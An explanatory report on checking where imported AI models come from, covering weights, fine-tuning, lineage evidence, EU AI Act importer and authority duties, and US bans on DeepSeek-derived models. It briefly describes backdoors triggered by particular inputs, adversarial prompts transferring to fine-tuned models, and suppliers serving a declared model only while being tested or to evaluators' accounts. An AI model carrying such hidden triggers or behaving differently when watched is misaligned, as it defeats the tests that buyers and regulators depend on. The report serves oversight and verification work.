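# Verifying the provenance of foreign AI models entering a market

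## What does it mean to verify where an AI model comes from?

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Developers sell models to customers abroad, publish them for anyone to download, or keep them on their own servers and charge for access. A model's provenance is who made it, what they made it from, and what anyone has done to it since. Verifying provenance means checking the supplier's account against evidence, preferably evidence the supplier does not control.

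The question matters more now because few firms train a large model from scratch. Most start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them. Users created about 100,000 of these in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. Much of this sharing crosses borders. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that cites Hugging Face data.

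### The parts of a model

As a product, a language model is mostly a folder of files. The weight files take up nearly all the space. A model with 70 billion parameters (here meaning weights) needs about 140 gigabytes if each weight takes 16 bits. Trained weights do nothing alone, according to the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), but anyone who combines them with the model's architecture can run or adapt the model with very little computing power. Code defines the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, and a short configuration file gives details such as the number and width of the layers. Another small file, the tokenizer, cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because the model works only on numbers. Even genuine weights produce nonsense if they are used with the wrong tokenizer.

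Most published models also come with a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, training data and limitations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about two thirds of the models on Hugging Face had one. Developers seldom release the training data itself with the weights.

A model also needs software to run it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how much of a model its developer has released, lists this inference code as a separate component, which includes outside libraries and any code that prepares the input or cleans up the output. Operators usually add a system prompt, which is text that the software places ahead of every user's message ("never recommend a drug dose", for instance). The system prompt can change a product's behaviour a good deal, and an operator can rewrite it in a minute without touching the weight files.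 *Recital 97* of the EU's AI Act also distinguishes a model from the system built around it, treating the model as an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The phrase "the weights" can be ambiguous. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists several sets of weights that a single project may produce: the base weights, checkpoints saved partway through training, versions adapted to a task, and compressed versions. A document that gives only a model's family name does not show which of these the buyer has received.

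### How one model becomes another

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, define it as follows. The developer takes the parent model's weights θ as a starting point, together with a dataset D of inputs x and wanted outputs y, and adjusts the weights to minimise

−Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over all the pairs in D.

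The adjustment makes the wanted answers more probable. It usually produces a model of the same shape with somewhat different numbers in it. The operation runs only from parent to child, so the child can inherit the parent's weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which hostile prompts developed on a base model transferred better to its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. A buyer therefore has reason to want to know the parent's name even when the product seems to work well.

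Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, which makes it far cheaper to run. The rounding can reduce accuracy, and it changes the weight files without any further training. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if someone produced it from that model by operations such as further training or quantization, and as unrelated if its developer trained it independently from scratch. Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, which gives the result more than one parent.

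Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying any weights, is harder to place. The student can differ from its teacher in size and architecture. It fits neither half of that definition neatly, because nobody processed the teacher's weights, but the student's training was hardly independent. The student can also imitate its teacher well. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to research on older language services in which imitators trained on a service's answers became difficult for users to tell from the original in ordinary use.

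### Three ways into a market

A foreign model can arrive as downloaded weights, as a remote service, or as a component inside another product.

Border controls suit only some of the ways a model can enter a market. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance, the authorities check products that a trader is about to place under the customs procedure called "release for free circulation". They must suspend the release if the required documents are missing, or if there is reasonable doubt that those documents are authentic, accurate and complete. A very similar check would be useful for imported models, but a download involves no consignment and no customs declaration. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions* for traders state that services and intangible goods such as software enter the EU duty free. With a remote service, the weights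 stay on the maker's machines and only questions and answers cross the border, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The exception is a model on a physical disk, which Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act also lists as a way of placing a model on the market. Shipping a 140-gigabyte model this way is feasible, but there is little reason to do it.

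World trade rules have not created a checkpoint for downloads either. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which lapsed in March 2026 when they failed to agree on an extension. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, does not expect countries to start charging duties immediately, because it is hard to do in practice. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a later meeting did not resolve the matter. A state that wanted to tax or inspect downloads would first need a way to detect them.

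An AI model built into another product goes through customs only if that product is physical. An official can hold back a hospital scanner with a model on its internal drive, but the scanner's papers may never mention the model. If the product is software, it arrives by download, and the firm that installs it may not know what it contains. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly exposing themselves through open-source software that relies on Chinese models.

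A government can still reach a remote service that passes through no customs post, because somebody has to operate it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from the exporting side. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. A developer cannot do this with published weights, because it no longer controls the copies.

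### An invented case: the triage assistant

Suppose a European firm imports an AI assistant that helps emergency department nurses decide which patients a doctor should see first. Its maker, based outside the EU, says it built the assistant by fine-tuning a named open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on emergency records and then quantizing it. Hospitals can install the assistant on their own servers or use it through the maker's API.

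The importer has files containing the quantized weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and the surrounding software. It also has an API key and documents, including a model card, a list of file hashes (short values computed from each file, which change if the file does), a description of the training data and a report of test results. Because the named base model is open-weight, the importer can also download it from its original developer.

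The party verifying the model does not have the training data or logs and cannot inspect the maker's servers. It must therefore take on trust that the fine-tuning began from the named model, that the emergency records were what the maker says they were, that the API runs the same weights and system prompt as the installed version, and that the test report describes this version and not last year's. Ogawa and colleagues describe a buyer in a similar position, a company that has hired an outside firm to fine-tune a model and can access the result only through an API. That buyer wants to know whether the delivered model comes from the base model it specified, and whether each later update still does.

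How much the importer can find out depends on its access. With white-box access, which the importer has for the installed version, it can examine the model's weights. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read the answers, which is all that most APIs allow. Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each piece of text, which Ogawa and colleagues call gray-box access. The importer can study the base model as closely as it likes, but it can reach the product that hospitals use on the remote service only through an API, an imbalance that is common in this field.

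### Four claims in the documents

The maker's documents make several claims at once, and it helps to pull them apart, because evidence for one may be worthless for another.

An identity claim is a claim that the files are the declared ones, or that a remote service is running the declared files. Verifiers check it by comparing the files with a reference copy, either bit by bit or through their hashes. A match does not show how the files were made or whether they are any good.

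A model's lineage is the part of its provenance that covers which earlier models it was built from. The triage maker claims one particular parent, while other developers claim to have built from none. The evidence has to come from similarities between models' weights or answers. A claim of no parent is much harder to support than a claim of one, since it means ruling out every candidate, including unpublished models. There is also reason to doubt such claims, as *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) refers to earlier reports that some supposedly independent models were probably fine-tuned from existing ones. Developers' documentation is of limited help. Of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models examined in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6 percent named a base model. Some of the rest may have none, but *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool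 for checking lineage, notes that Hugging Face does not verify the base models that developers name.

A process claim describes how a model was trained, including what data and methods were used and which records were left out. Finished weights are poor evidence for such claims, so the checker depends mainly on records made during training. Public documentation is sparse. Only 7.1 percent of the models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* named their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues found that 39 percent did, but they looked only at the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, which developers may well document more carefully than the rest. Naming a dataset also does not prove that the model was trained on it.

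A behaviour claim is a claim that the model performs and refuses as stated, for example that it ranks chest pain above a sprained ankle and declines to prescribe. The importer can best test this claim for itself, because it needs only inputs and the model's answers. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so it can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it.

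Either claim can be true when the other is false. A maker could fine-tune the triage assistant from a different model of similar quality and still match every figure in the test report. A service running the declared weights can also give worse answers than documented, because of a changed system prompt or a software fault. Zhang and colleagues argue that a difference in measured behaviour shows that a service does not reproduce the official one, but does not identify the cause or the model behind it.

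### Mistaken, careless and deceptive suppliers

A supplier may make a false claim by mistake. Ogawa and colleagues note that a model's stated lineage can differ from its true one without any bad intent, as when a model card has a missing or wrong entry, or a third party re-uploads someone else's model. A careless supplier doesn't check whether its claim is true. It might accept a contractor's word for the base model, or quantize the assistant to save memory and leave the old test results in place. A deceptive supplier knows that the claim is false and profits from it, most obviously by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one.

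Zhang and colleagues studied a market where such substitution would be profitable: "shadow APIs", or unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They tested 24 model endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. That gap would be alarming in a hospital, but three grey-market resellers are little evidence of how ordinary software suppliers behave. The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" when the evidence points to a different model from the one on sale, and add that the term does not establish the operator's intent. *modelDNA* is more cautious still. It treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make, so its tool declines to give a verdict when the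 evidence is weak.

A check that catches a supplier's mistake may not catch deliberate deception. If the triage maker packs the wrong weight file by accident, the importer can compute the file's hash and see that it differs from the one on the maker's list. But a maker who swaps the model on purpose will list the hash of the swapped file, so the hashes will match. The maker can also edit the configuration file and the model card to fit the swapped model. On an API, it can run the declared model while the importer is testing and switch to a cheaper one afterwards. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks in one period does not show that a service stays the same later.

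To avoid relying on the maker, the importer can get a reference copy of the base model from somebody else, but it cannot do this for the triage assistant. Fine-tuning and quantization have changed the assistant's weight files, so their hashes will not match those of the public model, and only the maker has a reference copy of the finished product.

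## What does European law require importers and authorities to check?

European law requires importers to confirm that certain documents and marks exist, and it lets public authorities look deeper if they choose to. It does not give importers the reference copy they lack. The importers' duties have not begun yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for AI systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products.

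The triage assistant would fall under the earlier date because Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The assistant may also be a medical device, in which case the Omnibus directs its maker to the assessment procedure in medical-device law.

### The importer's four checks

*Article 23* of the AI Act, which the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, requires the importer to verify four things before it places a high-risk system on the market:

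1. The provider has carried out the conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.
2. The provider has drawn up the technical documentation.
3. The system bears the CE marking, by which a provider indicates that a product meets EU requirements, and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions for use.
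4. The provider has appointed an authorised representative, meaning a person or firm in the Union with a written mandate to act for it.

These four checks cover documents and marks. The wording suggests that they are sufficient, because the importer must ensure conformity "by verifying that" the four items are in place. The importer does not have to read the technical documentation, open the weight files or run the model. An honest importer could therefore complete all four checks even if the triage maker had secretly used a different base model.

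The importer must also hold a system back if the importer has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act, or that someone has falsified the system or its documents. If the system presents a risk, the importer must tell the provider, the representative and the market-surveillance authorities. The duty to hold a system back covers cases that the four checks can miss, since false documents can be complete. But Article 23 doesn't require the importer to look for such reasons. An importer that computes the hashes and finds an unexplained mismatch will probably have to stop the sale, while one that never computes them may have no reason to suspect a problem. A court might decide that any careful importer would have noticed an obvious discrepancy, but no court can have ruled on this yet.

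For ten years, the importer must keep the declaration, the instructions and any certificate from an outside assessor, and make sure that authorities can get the technical documentation. It does not have to keep the weight files or their hashes. If the assistant harms a patient in 2030, investigators may find complete paperwork but no record of which file the hospital received. Article 23 also requires that storage and transport do not jeopardise compliance. For software, the obvious equivalent would be to show that nobody has altered the files, but the article does not mention this.

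Other businesses in the chain do similar checks. The authorised representative confirms that the provider has drawn up the documents, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). A distributor checks for the marking, the declaration and the instructions, and that the provider and importer have met some of their own duties, such as putting their names on the product, according to SpringLex's *Article 24 Obligations of distributors*. Three businesses may therefore confirm that much the same documents exist, but none of them has to compare the documents with the files. An importer that sells the system under its own name or modifies it substantially becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on heavier duties.

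### Do the documents identify the weights?

*Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain, including information directly relevant to provenance. The provider must describe any pre-trained systems it took from third parties and how it modified them, which for the triage assistant should mean naming the base model. It must also describe where the training data came from, how it has changed the system over time, and how the current version relates to earlier ones. The documentation must state the version and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

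Annex IV does not require a hash. A version number is a much weaker link between documents and files, because the provider chooses it. The triage maker could label two different weight files "version 2.1", by accident or on purpose, and a reader of the signed test report could not tell which file the testers had used.

The declaration of conformity comes closer, because Annex V of the Act requires it to give the system's name and type and any additional unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace the system. A hash would serve this purpose well, but a serial or version number would presumably do too, since the Act does not require the reference to depend on the files' contents.

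General-purpose models have their own list, *Annex XI*, which covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, release date, training methods, data, computation and energy use. An inspector with the weight files can count the parameters, which would expose a crude substitution, such as a model with 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. The count would not distinguish a fine-tuned model from its parent, because the two normally have the same number of parameters. Annex XI does not require a hash, nor does it expressly require the parent's name.

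The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the clearest request for a hash. Providers that sign the Code commit to recording all the information listed in its model documentation form. The "Model authenticity" field is for evidence of provenance, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes files or a web address if it runs a service. Another field is for the names of any general-purpose models the provider built on.

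This is useful but has gaps. The provider must give the authenticity evidence only "where available". A web address identifies a service, not the weights behind it. The form also marks the hash as information for authorities, who must request it, so firms that build products on the model have no right to it under the Code. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, because any firm can download the files and compute the hash itself. A firm that receives a closed model's files under contract needs the hash more, because it has no public copy to compare them with.

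The Commission could close some of these gaps without a new law. Article 11, as reproduced by SpringLex, lets it amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, and *Article 53* gives it a similar power over Annex XI. The Digital Omnibus amended other annexes but not these two.

### Models without an importer

The Act defines an importer as someone in the Union who places on the market an AI *system* bearing the name of a person from a non-EU country. A general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different products, is not a system on its own. A European firm that passes on only a foreign model therefore has no importer duties under Article 23.

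The duties fall on the model's provider instead. Under Article 53, the provider must write the Annex XI documentation, give it to authorities on request, and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before placing the model on the market. The representative's task is broader than an importer's, since it must verify that the provider has met all its obligations under Article 53. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

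Open-source models are exempt from many of these requirements. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and basic information about the model are public, the provider need not write the documentation, inform downstream firms or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the exemption on the grounds that developers can't control what others do with released weights, so more of the burden shifts to whoever puts the model to use.

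The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, equates this with about 70 billion parameters, but the amount of training text also matters. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. The triage assistant's base model could therefore be exempt. Its developer would not have to tell anyone how it tested the model, although the importer would have the weights, which are better evidence of identity than a form.

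The duties of a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model are less clear. Teichmann calls for guidance on when such a firm becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which few fine-tuners will approach. A firm that exceeds that threshold has to document only its own changes. The triage maker would probably stay below it, but would still be the provider of a high-risk system and have to write the Annex IV documentation.

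A remote service may have no importer. If a hospital buys API access directly from the foreign maker, no European firm has placed the system on the market under the maker's name. The hospital and the maker's authorised representative may then be the only parties in the Union with duties under the Act.

### What authorities can demand

National market-surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including the triage assistant. *Article 74* gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data sets, where their task requires it. They can obtain source code only by a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess conformity and have found checks based on the data and documentation insufficient.

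Although the article does not mention weights, it gives authorities a way to get them by extending the EU's general market-surveillance law to AI systems. That law lets an authority buy a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it. An authority could order the triage assistant as an ordinary hospital would, then compare the files it receives with those the maker hands over for inspection. This would test whether both sets of files contain the same model, and the maker would have trouble preparing for it. Article 74 also lets authorities use this power remotely, which suits software.

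If investigators need information about a base model and its developer won't provide it, they can ask the AI Office to enforce access under *Article 75*. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days, but it may have little to pass on if the developer is exempt from documentation duties. Under the same article, the AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained it. The exceptions, which include regulated products and several other categories, stay with national authorities.

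The Commission's powers over general-purpose models go further. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if the documents and information it has requested are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or by other means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details this access and expressly lists the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. An evaluator with access to both could hash the weights on the provider's own servers and compare the result with any hash in the provider's documentation.

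The implementing regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access. A provider that cannot see the tests in its logs will find it harder to prepare for them. But if it has set up a special account for the evaluators, it can still tell which questions come from them and could answer those with a different model. Access to the hosting infrastructure protects against this better than keeping the questions secret.

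If a system does not comply, authorities can order its provider to correct it, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can require similar measures for general-purpose models. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. A recall works reasonably well for a product installed in a few dozen hospitals, but not for published weights.

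Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, wherever they are headquartered, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Importers that breach Article 23 face the same maximum under *Article 99.4(c)* of the Act, as reproduced by myctrl.tools. The maximum for misleading an authority is 1 percent or €7.5 million. For smaller companies, each maximum is the lower of the two amounts, a concession that the Digital Omnibus extended to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises.

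### Enforcement so far

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The exception for high-risk systems is more generous. A system placed on the market before the rules begin to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The triage maker would therefore benefit from selling before December 2027, at least to private hospitals.

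The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the Union, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the Office now expects providers to have worked out whether they fall under the rules, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The questions are mostly about whether providers have done their paperwork. Mätzler also reports that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on others' models. The whistleblower channel may be especially valuable for checking provenance, because an employee can know that a model card is false when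 no outsider could tell.

Model evaluations need specialists, and the Commission has few of them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. That figure excludes the rest of the AI Office, and the Commission can also hire outside experts. Still, it can examine only a small number of models closely and will presumably choose the most capable ones, so a mid-sized foreign model inside a hospital product is unlikely to be a priority. The Digital Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

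### Limits on access

Trade secrets restrict private buyers more than they restrict authorities. A provider may cite them to limit what it tells firms that build on its model. Authorities can obtain secret information, but they and the Commission's outside experts must keep it confidential. An authority might therefore know that a model's documents are false and still have to be careful about what it tells an importer.

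A provider with no presence in the Union is harder to check. Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers both in the Union and in third countries. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office power to enter business premises for the systems it directly supervises, but only in the Union. If the training logs are on a server elsewhere and the provider refuses to share them, officials cannot go and get them. They can fine the provider, though collecting the money may be difficult, or shut it out of the market. Those penalties are a much stronger threat to a company with many European customers than to one that merely publishes weights. Importers are easier to reach, which is one reason to give them duties, but they can't hand over records they never had.

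Some trade agreements also restrict demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing or selling software from another member. Regulators can still require a company to provide the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. The USMCA does not bind the EU, but Article 207 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement contains a similar ban. Its exceptions cover courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect users' safety online, and the agreement's general and security exceptions can apply to certification procedures. A rule that every British AI developer must deposit its code before selling in the EU would be hard to reconcile with this agreement. A targeted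 request under Article 74 of the AI Act looks easier to defend, particularly because the authority must try other methods first.

Neither clause mentions weights. The bans probably do not cover them, because programmers do not write weights the way they write source code, but a provider resisting inspection could argue that they do. Requiring providers to disclose only a hash would avoid the dispute, because a hash reveals neither the code nor the weights.

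### Are penalties a substitute for tests?

Critics object that authorities can demand documents but cannot tell whether they are true. Henry makes this complaint about training data in *The Article 10 verification gap*, a post on a Commission consultation forum. He argues that providers answer requests with written declarations, and that authorities have no independent technical way to verify them. He proposes that providers sign a single hash of the whole training data set, which an authority could check without seeing the data. Henry founded the company Veraxis and is promoting his own protocol.

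He overstates the problem, because Article 74 entitles authorities to the data sets themselves as well as to a declaration about them. But he is right that the hardest part is showing that the triage maker trained the model on the emergency records it hands over. The signed hash would not settle that either, because it would show only that the data had not changed since the maker signed it. That is useful if the maker signed before training, but much less so if it signed when the authority asked.

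Defenders of the present approach can argue that authorities do not need to verify every claim if the penalties for lying are high enough. A provider that falsifies its papers risks a fine and the loss of the European market, and the test reports carry the names of the people who signed them. Civil liability is a further deterrent. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person can claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the Union. This gives importers a reason to check more than Article 23 requires, or to insist on a contract that makes the manufacturer pay for such claims.

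How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. A fine of F deters a supplier that cares only about money if pF exceeds its gain from lying, where p is the probability that an authority detects the lie and collects the fine. Suppose the triage maker is a small company with a turnover of €10 million. The maximum fine for breaching its duties as a provider is 3 percent of turnover, or €300,000. If p is one in ten, the expected fine is €30,000, and the maker could easily save more than that by running a cheaper model. Losing its European customers would hurt more, but that loss must also be multiplied by p. The deterrent is much stronger for a large developer, which has billions in turnover at stake and gets more attention from regulators, than for the small foreign suppliers that importers know least about.

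Better tests raise p, and some would take little effort. If the declaration of conformity contained a hash of the weights, an authority could buy the assistant and compute the hash in a few minutes to check whether it had received the declared files. If the declaration gives only a version number, the authority has to ask the maker which files are the right ones.

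## When does a model count as foreign?

European law sets much the same requirements for a model whether its developer is in Paris or Beijing. Some American rules instead exclude certain models because of who developed them, regardless of how well the models perform or how accurate their documents are. Hashes cannot determine whether a model is foreign under such rules. An authority might confirm that it has exactly the declared files and still have to decide how much foreign ancestry makes a model foreign.

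The definition of a foreign model affects many products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. South Korea has had a similar argument over which entries in a state contest counted as home-grown.

### The ban in US defense law

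One American rule already in force is section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets US military policy. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered" AI from the department's systems and devices. Contractors may not use covered AI to perform defense contracts either. The ban applies to any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also applies to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20 percent.

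For other foreign companies, a ban is optional. The Secretary had to consider issuing guidance against AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company", and contractors must obey any such guidance. The category includes companies on certain government lists and AI companies based in a covered nation, which the law firm Freshfields lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, presumably qualify, but section 1532 lets contractors use their models unless the Secretary issues such guidance.

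The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research and testing. The ban has no exception for a contractor that did not know what its software contained, so a contractor could break the rule by using a product whose supplier had quietly renamed a DeepSeek model. The section does not tell contractors how to check for this.

Whether section 1532 covers a fine-tuned model depends on the words "developed by", because the section doesn't mention derivatives, fine-tuning or weights, or define "successor". The most natural reading of "successor" is a later model from DeepSeek itself, since DeepSeek must have developed the successor too. On that reading, an American firm that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model may escape the ban by becoming the developer of the result. But the text also supports a stricter reading, under which anyone who runs the fine-tuned model is still using DeepSeek's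 AI because it contains weights that DeepSeek developed.

A company in one country can also build its model from one developed in another. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 70-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 model. Under section 1532 this looks like a DeepSeek model, although Meta did nearly all the training. If an American firm had fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same answers, it might have produced almost identical weights, and the section would probably not cover them.

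AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires standards for removing the "DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from intelligence agencies' national security systems. A DeepSeek model running inside another company's program is arguably not the DeepSeek application.

### Proposals to go further

The Senate Armed Services Committee has returned to the subject in its fiscal 2027 defense bill, reported in June and reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The title of section 1651 refers to "improvements" to the guidance and prohibition on certain AI in section 1532. Section 1652 concerns an AI "bill of materials", a list of a product's components. If Congress wants the ban to cover derivatives, this bill is an obvious place to do it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National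 Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with a Senate version that only the committee had passed.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 House bill, would instead have a federal council keep a list of foreign adversaries' AI, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Agencies would review listed products for removal. The council could take a product off the list after a certification that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. A fine-tuned model would raise the same difficulty, because whoever signs the certification has to know what "developed" includes.

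Two House committees want the restrictions to cover more buyers. Their joint report of November 2026 recommends barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026). The report also calls for a standard on where companies get their models. In the foreword, the committees acknowledge that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

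The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that White House officials favour bans on specific models over a blanket ban. A selective ban would need a definition of derivatives even more than a blanket ban would. If the government banned a single Kimi model, sellers could alter the weights slightly so that the hash no longer matched, and offer them under another name the next day.

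### A disclosure plan and two cases behind it

The US Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. The aim is to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

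One case that drew Congress's attention was Composer 2, a model that the American company Anysphere offers in its coding tool, Cursor. Anysphere built it on a version of Kimi but sold it under its own name. The public learned of the base model only after an independent developer identified it, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the House report by the Indian news agency IANS. IANS does not describe the developer's method, which may have been a technical comparison or may simply have been spotting a telltale name in the software.

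Airbnb told House investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, including one that powers an assistant for guests and hosts and another that summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. It told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", but did not say how it measures this or whether a customised Qwen model still counts as Chinese.

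Financial records would not have shown this use. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company the committees also investigated, both said they had paid no Chinese model developer. Yet DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

A disclosure rule would work best for companies like Airbnb, which chose its models and knows what they are. It would work less well for a firm that buys software from a supplier such as Anysphere, because the firm can disclose only what the supplier has told it. The rule would also need to deal with heavily altered models. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that a spokesperson described as "substantially retrained". Because the plan is meant to "name and shame" companies, they would have good reason to argue that substantial retraining had made a model their own.

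### The customs test

Customs officials have long had to assign a single origin to goods made in several countries. In US law, such a good comes from the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning that it became a new article with a different name, character or use. The Supreme Court applied this idea in 1908 when it ruled that imported corks were still corks after a brewer had treated them so that they could seal beer bottles. Under a similar test in EU customs law, a good comes from the country where it last underwent substantial processing that led to a new product or was an important stage of manufacture.

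American courts and officials have also applied the test to programmed products. In 1982, the US Court of International Trade ruled that programming a foreign memory chip in the United States substantially transformed it because the programming gave the chip its function. Customs officials have generally not considered copying finished software onto a device to be a substantial transformation.

A downloaded model does not pass through customs, but US agencies also use the test to decide which products they may buy under trade agreements. How they would apply it to weights is partly guesswork. To see where it might differ from section 1532, suppose DeepSeek developed the triage assistant's base model, an American firm altered it in the United States, and a US military hospital wants to use the result. The table gives the likely answers for five versions.

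| What the American firm did | Section 1532 | Customs test |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed the model | Banned | Chinese |
| Quantized it | Almost certainly banned | Chinese |
| Fine-tuned it on emergency records | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trained it further, with more computing than the original | Unclear, but the case for a ban is weaker | Probably American |
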